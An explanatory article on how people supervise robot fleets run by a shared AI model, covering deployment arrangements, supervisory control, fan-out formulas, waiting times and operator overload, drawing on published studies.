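# Human oversight of one AI system that acts through many robots

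## What does it mean for one AI system to act through many bodies?

Human oversight of robot fleets is the work people do to keep groups of machines safe and useful while software makes most of the moment-to-moment decisions. In this field, a robot is any physical body that software controls, including driverless cars, drones and humanoids. An operator is a person who supervises or assists robots, usually from a distance.

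Since the 1960s, engineers have studied how people supervise remote machines, but using one AI system to control a whole fleet is newer. A company can train a single model and load it into every robot it builds, or put one program in charge of all the traffic on a warehouse floor. The number of robots can then grow much faster than the number of people watching them.

"One AI system" is a loose phrase, though. It covers at least three arrangements, and they go wrong in different ways.

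### Copies, planners and online services

The simplest arrangement is to copy the model. A neural network's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and a company can put the same weights on any number of computers. *Helix*, introduced by the Californian robot maker Figure in February 2025, works this way. It is a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements. Its larger part, with 7 billion weights, processes the scene and the instruction seven to nine times a second and condenses them into a string of numbers. A much smaller part combines that string with new camera images and issues movement commands 200 times a second. Both parts run on chips inside the robot.

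Figure loaded identical weights into two robots and had them put away groceries together. Each robot had its own cameras and did its own computing. Neither had special training or a fixed role; prompts such as "Hand the bag of cookies to the robot on your right" divided the work. According to Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*, a successor model, Helix 02, controls a robot's whole body with one network and unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher in a four-minute run without human help.

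Brett Adcock, Figure's chief executive, has said that the company's robots "can share a neural network". Sharing a network doesn't require a live link between the robots. *Fleet Learning in AI Humanoids*, a mid-2026 survey that Shimabukuro wrote with help from the AI model Claude, found no published evidence that any company synchronises the weights of working robots in real time. Companies retrain the model centrally, test it and send it out as a versioned release, a cycle that takes hours or days. If one robot drops a plate, the others don't change until a later release takes account of it. If a release has a fault, so does every robot that installs it.

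Robots directed by a central planner, by contrast, need very little intelligence of their own. *DeepFleet* (Amazon Robotics, 2025) describes a warehouse floor as a network of marked locations, across which robots carry shelves or parcels on orders from "a centralized coordinator". Each robot can only drive forward, turn, load, unload or wait. The hard part is managing traffic, because hundreds of robots moving at once can cause jams and deadlocks even when each one is working properly.

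In mid-2025 Amazon announced its millionth robot, in a network of more than 300 sites, and said that its DeepFleet model would coordinate the robots' movements and improve their travel time by 10%. The 10% is Amazon's own figure, and the technical paper claims less. It tests how well four versions of the model forecast the next 60 seconds of robot traffic, and leaves routing to be built on the model later.

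In the remaining arrangement, the model runs on distant servers. Each robot sends its camera images over a network and waits for movement commands. Physical Intelligence, a company that trains general-purpose robot models, has used both this method and onboard copies, according to Modal, the cloud provider that hosts its remote set-up. Onboard copies are reliable but need a costly chip in every robot. Running the model remotely removes the need for that chip but adds 10 to 15 milliseconds of network delay, by Modal's figures. The delay matters little in ordinary operation, but every robot needs the network all the time.

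| Arrangement | Example | Common to every robot | Separate for each robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of one model | Figure's Helix | Weights and updates | Cameras, computing, current task |
| Central planner | Amazon's warehouses | Planner, its updates, the network that carries orders | Carrying out each move; hardware may differ |
| Online service | Physical Intelligence's remote set-up | Weights, updates, servers, network | Cameras, motors, current task |

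Real fleets can combine a shared model with coordination between robots. For example, the newsletter The Rundown Robotics described seven Figure robots that all run the same model, Helix 02, and hand tasks to one another as their batteries run low.

Some researchers instead want to keep as much as possible separate. *Federated Single-Agent Robotics* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a fleet in which each robot has its own rules and its own authority to recover from trouble. A robot that gets stuck first tries to free itself, within a limit on time and attempts. If that fails, it turns to another robot, then to fleet-level software, and only then to a person. In the paper's tests, this contained failures better than designs that split each robot into several software agents. But the benefit concerns who is responsible for what. Two robots can still run the same version of the same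 skill, and a flaw in that skill would then appear in both, however carefully engineers divide the authority.

### A working day with 96 robots

In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (October 2026), Chao Yu and colleagues used up to 96 two-armed robots to improve a single model for each of five table-top tasks, such as folding a T-shirt or packing a phone into its box with the charger and manual. The model ran on six cloud servers. Each robot sent its images over one shared link and received about a second's worth of movement commands at a time, so the fleet shared weights and depended on an online service.

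Operators first demonstrated each task, then watched the robots try it and took over when they went wrong, and the model learned from those corrections. After that, the operators stopped correcting the robots and only marked each attempt as a success or a failure and reset the table. When an attempt failed, the software took up to three seconds of recording from just before the end, searched the fleet's stored successes for similar moments, and trained the model more heavily on what the successful robots had done there. The servers then used the new weights for every robot, so one robot's failure could change how all the others moved.

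Success at phone packing rose from 79.2% to 98.3%, measured over 120 trials on two robots that had contributed no training data. These are narrow tasks on one type of robot at one site, but the gain is large and came without new demonstrations.

The study also gives an early hint of the trouble with oversight. During the stage when operators watched the robots and took over, adding robots helped at first, but the gains then levelled off on two tasks and reversed on a third. Yu and colleagues suggest that the operators may have run out of capacity to monitor and intervene, but they also mention changes in the data, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

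Their log of one full-day run records 9,834 attempts by the fleet between 10:37 and 18:30. Thirty faults hit 22 of the robots, but software restarted the failed programs while the rest of the fleet kept working, so faults took up only 1.3% of robot time. Yet all 96 robots stood still from noon until one o'clock because the operators were at lunch. Yu and colleagues also project losses from faults in larger fleets, but their calculation leaves out failures of the cloud servers or the link, which could stop every robot at once.

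Outside such controlled settings, robots fail far more often. Salvador (2026) reported in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* that Figure's newest model, Helix 2.5, completed 56% of its household trials in 30 homes it had never encountered. This is real progress, since the same network completed only 9% without Figure's dataset of human behaviour, but a robot that fails 44% of its trials still needs a person to help it.

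### Supervisory control

The standard account of what that person does comes from Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In the 1960s, he and his colleague William Ferrell were studying how a person on Earth could operate a mechanical arm on the Moon. A radio signal takes more than two and a half seconds to make the round trip, so anyone who steers continuously is reacting to an old picture. Ferrell found that people coped by making a small move, waiting to see the result, and then making another, which worked but was slow.

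In 1967, Ferrell and Sheridan proposed giving the remote machine enough autonomy to finish a small task unaided, while a person set goals, monitored progress and stepped in at intervals. They called this supervisory control. Sheridan later divided the supervisor's role into planning the task, teaching it to the machine, monitoring, intervening, and learning from the result.

Operators originally gave up direct control of robots because the robots were far away. With fleets, the reason is usually the number of robots. One operator can't steer fifty robots, even if they are all in the next room, and can only supervise them.

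### What overseers do

Oversight involves at least five jobs, and a person well placed to do one of them may have no way to do another.

To notice a problem, the operator must spot that a robot is failing, or about to fail, when no alarm has gone off. This requires watching every robot constantly, and most of the time there is no problem to find. Answering a request is less work, because the robot has already flagged the problem and the operator only has to understand the scene and reply. To veto an action, the operator must learn what the robot is about to do in time to cancel it.

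Stopping a robot requires less understanding than any of these, but the robot needs a safe way to stop. A packing arm can usually freeze safely where it is, but a car halfway across a junction or a drone in the air can't.

Correcting the model, unlike the other interventions, means changing its weights, or the data used to train them, so that the error doesn't happen again. This doesn't help the robot that is in trouble now, and it affects every robot that receives the update.

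The 96-robot study shows that these jobs can be separated. In the later stage, its operators watched for safety problems and marked success or failure, which helped to correct the model, but they never took over a robot's arms to fix a mistake. Taking over might not have helped much. When six people operated the robots remotely on the same tasks, their success rate was on average 16.7 percentage points below that of the final models. The scoring may have been too strict for them, since on three of the tasks more than eight seconds without progress at any step counted as failure, but the result is still a reason not to assume that a robot does better once a human takes the controls.

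### Approving, vetoing, answering

Fleets also differ in when a person gets involved, and there are three main possibilities.

In the strictest arrangement, the robot proposes each action and waits for approval. The phone-packing task has ten steps, and the 96-robot fleet made about 24 attempts a minute, so approving every step would have meant up to 240 decisions a minute, or four a second. Step-by-step approval makes sense for one slow robot, or for rare actions with grave consequences, but it can't be the everyday arrangement for a large fleet.

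A looser arrangement, which researchers call management by exception, lets the robot act unless someone objects in time. Sheridan and William Verplank put approval and veto on neighbouring levels of their 1978 ten-level scale of automation, and on a quiet day the two can look alike to the operator. But if the operator is distracted, a robot that needs approval waits and the company loses some time, while a robot subject to a veto goes ahead and its action is recorded as one to which nobody objected.

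The third possibility is remote assistance, in which a person gives advice or confirmation only when a robot asks for it, and does not steer. Much of the remote staffing of robotaxis follows this pattern. It saves the most labour, since robots that are working properly take up none of the operator's time. But it depends entirely on robots asking at the right moments, and a robot that goes wrong without detecting a problem won't ask. The home-robot company 1X partly avoids this problem with a variant for its NEO humanoid. Salvador reports that owners can book a remote expert in advance for unfamiliar or complicated chores, so a person rather than the robot judges which tasks will need help.

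This leaves two questions. The first is how many robots one person can attend to. Researchers call this number fan-out and calculate it from how long a robot can go without attention and how long each intervention takes.

Robots that share the same weights, planner or network link are not independent and can all need help at once, whereas separate machines with separate faults tend to need it at different times. Twenty robots that each call an operator once an hour produce a call every three minutes on average, which may be manageable. If all twenty call in the same minute, most will have to wait.

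## How is the number of robots one person can supervise calculated?

Suppose each robot works well on its own for nine minutes, then needs one minute of an operator's attention before it can work for another nine. After attending to one robot, the operator has time to give nine others a minute each before the first needs attention again. One person can therefore supervise ten robots, with no time left over.

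Nine minutes is this robot's neglect time, meaning how long an operator can ignore it before its performance falls below an acceptable level. One minute is its interaction time, which is how long an operator needs to restore that performance. Dividing neglect time by interaction time gives the number of other robots that fit into the gap, and adding one counts the original robot:

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

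Olsen and Goodrich's *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003) reaches the same formula from the share of a person's time each robot takes up, which it calls robot attention demand. This share is interaction time divided by the whole cycle, here 1 / (1 + 9), or 0.1. If each robot takes a tenth of a person's time, one person can run ten. *A Practical Framework of Key Performance Indicators* (2026), which covers field tests of robot teams for the Moon and planets, still uses the measure, subtracting it from one to get an "autonomy ratio", 0.9 in this example.

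Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out* (2004), wrote the equation differently:

fan-out = activity time / interaction time

Activity time is how long a robot makes progress after a command, whether or not anyone is watching it. To connect it with neglect time, Olsen and Wood use the overlap, the fraction of the interaction during which the robot keeps working:

activity time = overlap × interaction time + neglect time

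If the robot works throughout the interaction, the overlap is 1, activity time is ten minutes and fan-out is 10, as before. If the robot stands still while the operator deals with it, the overlap is 0, activity time is nine minutes and fan-out is 9. The operator still handles ten robots in the second case, but one is always stopped for attention, so nine are working at any moment.

In the extreme case of driving a car, the overlap is almost complete because the car moves while the driver steers. But neglect time is close to zero, so one person can drive only one car. A factory robot may stand idle for a full day of setup and then run for months, so its fan-out is very high.

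### What better robots and better interfaces buy

| Neglect time | Interaction time | Fan-out |
|---|---|---|
| 9 minutes | 1 minute | 10 |
| 18 minutes | 1 minute | 19 |
| 9 minutes | 30 seconds | 19 |
| 18 minutes | 30 seconds | 37 |
| 9 minutes | 2 minutes | 5.5, so 5 whole robots |

Fan-out depends only on the ratio of neglect time to interaction time, so doubling the time a robot can work alone raises fan-out exactly as much as halving the time it takes to help. With one-minute interactions, each extra minute of neglect time adds one robot, however many there are already. But saving ten seconds of interaction adds more robots when the interaction is already short. Going from 60 seconds to 50 raises fan-out from 10 to 11.8, while going from 20 seconds to 10 raises it from 28 to 55.

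A higher fan-out isn't always worth having. Olsen and Goodrich point out that slowing a robot down lengthens its neglect time, because it takes longer to reach the next obstacle, but the robot also gets less done. Engineers could instead build a robot that takes its orders in formal logic and then works alone for a long time, but writing the orders might use up all the time saved.

Researchers still choose fleet sizes this way. *FleetScape* (2026), which describes a mixed-reality system for supervising inspection drones, used Olsen and Wood's form to plan a user study. In trial runs, each drone needed attention about once every 263 seconds. Launching a recharged drone took about 5 seconds of a pilot's attention, taking manual control 38, and redrawing a flight path 51. Launches made up about half of the interactions, so the average interaction lasted between 22 and 28 seconds, which gives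 a fan-out of about 9 to 12 drones.

Robots with learned skills can produce much larger ratios. In *Reverse to Advance* (2026), a robot practising a task with a disk ran for 2,472 seconds and needed 21 seconds of human help. Taken literally, those times give a fan-out of 118. The most demanding of the four tasks, which involved a test tube, gives about 32. The paper itself estimates only that ten such robots would occupy between 8.5% and 30.8% of one operator's time, depending on the task. It extrapolates this from a single robot and acknowledges that such averages don't limit how many alerts can arrive at once.

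### Measuring neglect time

The arithmetic is easy once someone has the two times, but neglect time is hard to measure because a robot's performance tends to decline gradually when nobody attends to it, and faster in a cluttered place than in an open one.

In *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005) measured that decline by forcing people to neglect a robot. Forty students guided a simulated robot through mazes. Each student attended to the robot for as long as they liked, then clicked a button to leave it. The software locked them out for a random period of up to a minute, during which they guided a second robot or did two-digit sums. The robot's score was its progress towards the goal as a fraction of the most it could have made at top speed. From 120 ten-minute sessions, the researchers drew one curve showing how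 performance fell during neglect and another showing how it recovered when the student returned.

The methods students used to control the robot differed greatly in how much neglect they allowed. Some students steered with a joystick, some told the robot what to do at the next junction, and others laid out a series of points for it to visit. In a typical maze, after 30 seconds of neglect, robots following a series of points were still performing at about 40% of capacity, while the others were at or near zero. Performance took time to start recovering after a student came back, and it could keep falling while the student worked out what the robot was doing.

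Someone must choose a minimum acceptable level of performance before a neglect time can be read from these curves. A lower threshold allows longer neglect, though recovery may also take longer. Fan-out therefore depends on the threshold, and a fan-out figure means little without it.

Crandall and colleagues repeated the exercise with a real wheeled robot in a condemned building, using eight experienced students and Tetris as the distraction. The robot that followed a series of points again tolerated neglect better, but the one that took junction-by-junction instructions reached a higher peak performance. The real robot could estimate its position only roughly, so the points students placed on the map didn't always match the right places in the building. Neglect times measured in a simulator may not apply to a real robot.

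Olsen and Wood first tried a simpler method without an operator. They placed a simulated robot at a random spot, gave it a random goal and timed how long it ran until it arrived or got stuck. The resulting neglect times were much longer than people allowed in practice, and videotapes showed why. Users redirected a robot early when they saw it heading for a dead end. They also doubted that robots could sort out small problems, so they set nearby goals that they felt sure the robots could reach. Olsen and Wood also lacked a good measure of the overlap between the robot's work and the user's attention, which added to the error. They switched to activity time because they could record it from real use.

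*Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) splits neglect time into how long a robot can manage alone and how long its operator thinks it can. The robot's actual ability sets the upper limit on fan-out, and the fan-out people achieve falls further below that limit as the operator's estimate becomes less accurate. In the study, both commonly used fan-out models overestimated fan-out.

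Neglect time also changes with the number of robots. In *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, Crandall and Cummings (2007) had 12 people supervise teams of two, four, six and eight simulated robots. With few robots, people had time to keep adjusting routes, which shortened neglect time. With more, they let robots continue to their goals, which also tended to be further away. The formula therefore gave a different fan-out for each team size. Teams of four to six robots performed best, but the formula gave a figure in that range only when it used measurements from teams of six or eight. Extrapolating from an operator with two robots would have given too low a number.

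### Testing the equation with races

To test their equation, Olsen and Wood had people search simulated mazes with three kinds of robot. Simple robots stopped at the first obstacle. Bouncing robots deflected off obstacles but got stuck in dead ends, and planning robots could see a short distance ahead and choose a path. Users controlled all three the same way, by dragging a marker to where the robot should go. If the interface determines interaction time, then activity time divided by fan-out, which Olsen and Wood call interaction effort, should be the same for all three kinds.

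Paid volunteers in the early runs often made little effort, so the researchers held races with cash prizes. Eight people each ran eight races, with ten targets to find and 18 robots available, which was more than anyone could use. The researchers measured fan-out as the average number of robots in motion.

| Robot | Share of maze filled by obstacles | Activity time | Fan-out | Interaction effort |
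|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 35% | 4.36 | 1.46 | 3.06 |
| Bouncing | 35% | 7.82 | 2.94 | 2.77 |
| Planning | 35% | 14.42 | 5.11 | 2.88 |
| Simple | 22% | 4.99 | 1.84 | 2.88 |
| Bouncing | 22% | 11.36 | 3.36 | 3.38 |
| Planning | 22% | 24.18 | 9.09 | 2.69 |

Smarter robots and emptier mazes greatly raised fan-out, but interaction effort stayed near 3, with no statistically significant difference between robot types. Olsen and Wood took this as support for the equation.

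However, part of the agreement follows from the arithmetic. If a user gives *n* commands in a race that lasts *T*, the average number of robots in motion is *n* × activity time / *T*. Dividing activity time by that number always gives *T* / *n*, the average gap between commands. The races established that people gave commands at about the same pace whichever robots they had, so better robots did more work for the same human effort. But this doesn't prove that people had reached the limit of what they could supervise.

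Fan-out fell when the interface got worse and when the robots moved faster. Olsen and Wood cut the display from 1600 × 1200 pixels to 800 × 600, so users had to scroll around the maze. Interaction effort rose by 46% for simple robots and by about 25% for the others, and the fan-out of the planning robots fell from 5.11 to 3.97. When simple robots moved three times as fast, their fan-out dropped from 2.54 to 0.89, meaning users couldn't keep even one robot moving all the time.

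A more direct way to measure fan-out is to keep adding robots until the results stop improving. At that point the operator has no attention left, and extra robots add nothing or become a distraction. Olsen and Wood avoided this method because every team size needs many runs with many people, and a realistic task can last from 20 minutes to several hours.

Crandall and Cummings tested teams of two, four, six and eight robots. Participants had eight minutes to fetch objects from a maze and bring every robot out. The number of objects they collected rose with team size up to six robots and then levelled off. People with six or eight robots left more of them in the maze when time ran out than people with two or four, so the best team size depends on how much losing a robot matters compared with missing an object.

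The task can also cause a plateau. If there are only two targets to reach, two robots are enough, however many the operator could handle. In Olsen and Wood's early tests, all the robots started in one corner and got in each other's way, which kept fan-out low until the researchers spread them around the edge of the maze. A fleet manager would need to rule out crowding before attributing a plateau to the operator.

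### Why interaction time grows with the fleet

Olsen and Wood divide an interaction into four parts. The operator looks over the robots and picks one, works out what it was doing and what has gone wrong, decides what it should do next, and enters the command. In their experience, entering the command took little of the time.

How long it takes to decide what a robot should do next depends mainly on the task and the robot. But choosing among fifty robots takes longer than choosing among five, and the operator has more situations to keep track of. Olsen and Goodrich thought that regaining context was probably the biggest limit on fan-out, no matter how capable the robots were. Software can choose the robot, but the operator may then not know why it was chosen. A crude selection rule can also fail badly. For example, software that always picks the robot making the least progress will keep sending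 the operator back to one with a broken wheel.

Even a little extra interaction time per robot can lower the limit considerably. In the opening example, suppose that each interaction takes three seconds longer for every robot in the fleet, because the operator has to look them all over. With seven robots, an interaction lasts 81 seconds, and the operator can serve the other six within the nine-minute neglect time. With eight, it lasts 84 seconds, and serving the other seven takes too long. The limit therefore falls from ten robots to seven. Doubling the neglect time to 18 minutes raises it only to 12, whereas the basic formula gives 19.

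The experimental evidence for this growth is mixed. When Olsen and Wood made bouncing robots five times as fast, fan-out fell from 4.44 to 1.62 and interaction effort fell from 3.51 to 2.53, as expected if people had fewer robots to monitor. But the faster robots may also have made people hurry. Crandall and Cummings found that interactions were about two seconds shorter with eight robots than with two. Their measure excludes the time spent choosing a robot, though, and they estimated that people chose the right one less often as the team grew.

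### Independence, averages and variation

The basic formula requires the robots to be alike. For a mixed team, Crandall and colleagues check whether each robot's neglect time is long enough for the operator to serve all the others. If one robot in the team of ten has a neglect time of only five minutes, the team fails the test, because the operator needs nine minutes to serve the other nine.

The robots must also be independent, which Crandall and colleagues define to mean that no robot can do another's job and no robot's performance depends on another's. In their experiment, they used measurements from one group of people to predict how fast a second group of 24 would find targets with teams of three robots. The predictions were close in simple mazes, but in complex mazes, people who had to give some or all of their robots junction-by-junction instructions finished much sooner than predicted.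 The robots were not independent, because any robot could collect any target, so these people stationed robots in different areas and waited for a target to appear near one of them. This helped the operators, but a fault common to all the robots would hinder them.

The operator must also be able to tell which robot needs help. *Scheduling Operator Attention for Multi-Robot Control* models the operator as a server and the robots as customers in a queue, where each robot can detect and report its own trouble. The formula also applies only when the operator deals with one robot at a time, so it doesn't cover an operator who directs a whole group with one command. Perkins (2025), in *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, counts this restriction among the structural limits of the older models.

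Finally, the formula uses averages, while real interactions vary in length. Mau and Dolan, in *Scheduling to Minimize Downtime in Human-Multirobot Supervisory Control* (2006), found that this variation can raise the number of robots one person serves if the scheduling favours short jobs. They simulated an operator with 25 robots, a neglect time of 180 units and jobs that took about 5, 25 or 45 units. The average job took 25 units, so the predicted number of robots served within one neglect period was 180 divided by 25, or 7.2. The simulated operator served 6.6 when taking jobs in order of arrival and 11.06 with a scheduling rule that favours short jobs. When all the jobs took about 15 units, the prediction was 12, and the same rule raised the number only from 10.88 to 11.55.

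*Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* (Mau, 2007) concludes that fan-out is in practice a lower limit on the maximum team size, although other researchers treat it as an upper limit. The 2006 simulations support this only when the operator chooses jobs well, since serving robots in order of arrival fell short of the prediction. The simulations also assume that each robot has advance information about how long its job will take and that the operator always follows the software's order.

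The rule lets one operator supervise more robots by putting off long jobs. In the simulation with three job lengths, a robot that never had to wait would need 25 units of attention in every 205. Eleven such robots would need 275 units, more than the 205 one operator has. Over a longer shift some of them would have to stand idle, so whether eleven is an acceptable number depends on how much waiting the work allows.

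## Why do people manage fewer robots than the formula predicts?

The basic fan-out formula counts the time an operator spends helping a robot, but not the time the robot spends waiting for that help. In the running example, a robot works alone for nine minutes and then needs one minute of attention, so one person can supervise ten. If each robot also waits two minutes for the operator, it performs below standard for up to three minutes per cycle instead of one, and one person can supervise only four.

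Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, revised the formula to include this delay (a UAV is an unmanned aerial vehicle, or drone):

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + wait time) + 1

With the figures above, capacity is 9 / (1 + 2) + 1 = 4 robots. A minute of waiting lowers capacity as much as an extra minute of helping. Because helping takes only a minute, even short waits matter. If each robot waited 40 seconds, capacity would fall from 10 to 6.4.

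### Three ways to keep a robot waiting

Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan had already described these delays in a 2003 report. Two robots, A and B, might get stuck at about the same time. If the operator spends a minute working out a new route for A, A waits during that minute even though it has the operator's full attention. Cummings and Mitchell call this a wait during the interaction. B waits in the queue because the operator is busy with A. If the operator hasn't noticed that B is stuck, B keeps waiting even after A starts moving again. Cummings and Mitchell attribute that delay to lost situation awareness, meaning that the operator no longer knows what is happening to each robot or what is likely to happen next.

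Interaction time already includes waits during the interaction, so the wait time in the equation covers only queues and unnoticed problems. Queues form because an operator can solve only one complex problem at a time, and working faster shortens them. An unnoticed problem can last for seconds or minutes, and working faster on the other robots doesn't reveal it.

### An experiment with four drones

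To measure the three waits, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people each supervise four simulated drones on a mission to attack air defences. The drones flew themselves and had targets and routes assigned before takeoff. Operators changed the routes when threats appeared or moved, rescheduled targets and, in most versions of the software, gave the orders to arm and fire. They also answered questions from a simulated commander in a chat window. Nine of the 12 were officers or officer cadets and nine had flown aircraft, but none had operated military drones. After 90 to 120 minutes of training, each person completed two half-hour sessions, one with seven events that forced a change of plan and one with 13.

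Each person used one of four scheduling displays:

- **Manual:** a table of times for each drone's targets and turning points.
- **Passive:** the same information as a coloured timeline.
- **Active:** a timeline that also highlighted periods when several drones would need the operator at once, and suggested changes.
- **Superactive:** a timeline with management by exception, in which the software armed and fired the weapons unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds.

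The software recorded mouse clicks and the times at which problems arose, and the researchers used these to sort the waits.

| Wait | What the researchers counted | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| During the interaction | Time from selecting a drone in trouble to sending it a solution | 81.5 s | 57.6 s |
| In the queue | Time a drone waited while the operator helped another, if the operator then went straight to it | 35.0 s | 43.4 s |
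| Unnoticed | Time a drone needed help while the operator did nothing | 263.7 s | 239.7 s |

Unnoticed problems accounted for 63% of waiting in the quieter session and 72% in the busier one. Typically, someone forgot to arm and fire at a target and left the drone circling, or let a drone fly into a threat area without redirecting it. When Cummings and Mitchell put the waits from the busier session into their equation, predicted capacity fell by 36% to 67%, depending on the display. It fell by 36% under management by exception, where the software had taken over the arming and firing but people still failed to notice when a route or schedule needed changing.

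Only three people used each display, so one unusually inattentive person could shift a group's average a lot. Unnoticed waits did not differ significantly across the four displays overall, and the difference between the active and superactive displays in the busier session was barely significant (p = 0.046). The exact percentages and the ranking of the displays are therefore weak evidence. The comparison between sessions is stronger because all 12 people did both, and it showed that queues and unnoticed waits clearly depended on how often plans had to change.

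Nobody in the experiment supervised more than four drones, so the lost capacity was calculated, not observed. The largest category also rests on an inference, because an operator who was thinking about a problem without touching the mouse would look the same in the records as one who had noticed nothing. Some of the 263.7 seconds may therefore have been spent thinking.

Other evidence supports the idea that operators often run short of attention. In *Dynamic Operator Overload*, Gartenberg, Trafton and colleagues (2014) tracked people's eyes as they kept simulated drones out of hazardous areas. Their model predicted when a person would fail to protect a drone, based on time pressure and where the person was looking. Alerts at those moments halved the rate of damage. In many of these cases, then, people still had time to act but were looking elsewhere.

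The alert can also come through touch. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026), people watching ground vehicles and drones for hazards rated their awareness higher when they received touch signals, alone or with visual ones, than when they received only visual signals. Their workload did not rise.

### Where the revised equation goes too far

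The equation can also give a number that is much too low. Crandall and Cummings (2007), in *Developing Performance Metrics for the Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, applied it to their maze experiment with teams of two to eight robots. Their published times give the following estimates.

| Robots in team | Average wait | Share of its time a robot spent waiting | Operator's busy time | Revised fan-out |
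|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.7 s | 18% | 74% | 1.8 |
| 4 | 26.9 s | 33% | 84% | 1.8 |
| 6 | 45.0 s | 43% | 90% | 1.7 |
| 8 | 67.6 s | 50% | 93% | 1.6 |

People did best with four to six robots, but the revised equation gives fewer than two for every team. Crandall and Cummings note that its answers are pessimistic but, unlike the basic formula's, consistent.

The revised equation is pessimistic because it treats the time a robot spends waiting as lost, even though the operator is helping other robots during that time. In the running example, suppose one operator has 20 robots. Working without a break, the operator takes 20 minutes to help them all, so in each 20-minute cycle a robot works for nine minutes, gets one minute of help and waits for ten. The revised fan-out is 9 / (1 + 10) + 1, or about 1.8. But at any moment about ten of the robots are working or receiving help, as the basic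 formula predicts.

This objection doesn't apply to waits caused by unnoticed problems, because no robot benefits from them. Unnoticed problems caused most of the waiting in the four-drone experiment and queues caused the least, so much of the reduction there still holds. A fleet manager would still do better to measure waits at the intended fleet size and check whether they are acceptable for the work than to rely on a single number from the equation.

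### Why 70% busy may already be too busy

A person also can't work well at full capacity for long. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which performance fell significantly once operators were busy more than 70% of the time. In the running example, each robot takes up a tenth of the operator's time, so a 70% ceiling allows seven robots instead of ten. The times for the test-tube task in *Reverse to Advance* give a fan-out of about 32, which the same ceiling reduces to 22.

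One reason is that requests don't arrive at even intervals, so robots sometimes have to wait for help. If requests arrive at random, an operator who is busy 70% of the time will already be busy when 70% of them arrive. In the simplest textbook model of a queue, the average wait is the fraction of time the operator is busy divided by the fraction they are idle, multiplied by the average length of an interaction. If interactions average one minute, the average wait is one minute when the operator is busy half the time, 2.3 minutes at 70% and nine minutes at 90%. Waits increase less steeply in a small fleet, because a robot that is already waiting can't make another request.

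The 70% figure isn't a universal limit, though. In Crandall and Cummings's maze task, operators were busy about 74% of the time with only two robots, and did best with teams that kept them busy 84% to 90% of the time. Leaving a robot idle in that task had little consequence beyond the objects it might have collected, but operators need more spare time where waiting is dangerous.

### Coming back to a robot

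Operators spend some of their busy time switching between robots, and researchers have found this time hard to measure. Crandall and Cummings estimated that their participants took about 1.7 seconds to switch, whatever the size of the team, but that is the time they took to decide which robot to help next. Understanding the robot's situation takes longer, and Cummings and Mitchell couldn't separate that time from the rest of the interaction because mouse clicks don't show when a person has understood a problem.

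Interventions take much longer in remote driving. Nickerson and Skiena (2005), in *Attention and Communication*, cite an experiment by Jean Scholtz and colleagues in which the average intervention lasted 161 seconds. Nickerson and Skiena doubt that anyone can drive one vehicle for that long while monitoring the others. They also argue that an operator's attention has to build up before taking control, so the operator must turn away from the other vehicles before the intervention begins. Scholtz, in *The Effect of Situation Awareness Acquisition in Determining the Ratio of Operators*, treats the time needed to understand a scene as a separate quantity when judging whether one person can control several self-driving vehicles.

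The interface can make switching between robots harder. Many drone displays spread information over camera feeds, instrument panels and flat maps. According to *FleetScape*, the operator then has to combine these views and mentally turn the map to match the direction the drone is facing. An operator who switches to a different drone every minute has to do this each time.

An operator's reaction time also depends on what they were doing before the call. According to Newcastle University's *Distractions significantly delay remote drivers’ reaction time* (2024), a reading task slowed remote drivers' reactions by an average of 5.3 seconds in a test with a real automated vehicle. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers about 74 metres in that time. A fleet operator will often be reading or thinking about something else, such as another robot, when a call comes.

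Colley, Westhauser and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing ROADS*, tested what happens when several cars request help at once. Their 23 participants guided one to four simulated cars through road works on a multi-lane road and had 120 seconds to deal with all the requests. A car that waited too long for instructions stopped and held up the traffic behind it.

Participants gave routes in three ways: drawing them with the mouse, placing a series of points, or choosing among paths that the car proposed. At the standard zoom level, answering one request took at least ten inputs by drawing, seven by placing points and three by choosing a path. When more requests came at once, participants missed more of them, and the cars whose requests they did handle waited longer. Missed requests rose most steeply when participants drew the routes, and were highest when four cars called at once. Average workload,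 on a 20-point scale, rose from 5.5 with one request to 9.5 with four.

Every car that needed help sent a request, so these participants didn't have to notice problems themselves. They were also young and had no experience of remote operation, and the simulator had no network delay, so the exact numbers may not apply to professionals. But the pattern fits the older work on queues, and it shows how strongly the results depend on the length of each interaction. Eye tracking showed that participants hardly looked at the list of waiting requests, and some asked for a display that would switch to the most urgent car automatically.

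People can also stay with one problem for too long. In the four-drone experiment, the active display was meant to reduce workload, but people who had it became absorbed in the bottlenecks it highlighted and kept trying to perfect the schedule. The software's suggestions dealt with one conflict at a time, and accepting a suggestion sometimes created another conflict. While people worked on problems that might arise later, they overlooked drones that needed help immediately, and long queues built up near the end of the sessions.

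An interface that allows only direct control also encourages people to work with one robot at a time. *HORUS* (2025) compared plain remote control with a mixed-reality display for managing a team of robots. People with plain remote control often handled the robots one by one, while those with the team display sent them to search different areas. Overall workload was nearly the same, at 2.48 and 2.43 on a five-point scale, so the main difference was how people divided their attention.

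An operator has to concentrate on one robot while staying ready for an alert from another, and Cummings and Mitchell describe these demands as conflicting. Suppressing the alerts would protect the operator's concentration, but robots would wait longer before the operator noticed that they needed attention.

### Too little to do

People lose track when very little happens, as well as when they are overloaded. They become bored, and if the automation has nearly always been right, they may stop checking it, which is known as complacency. Giving each operator fewer robots or making the robots more capable would therefore address only the overload.

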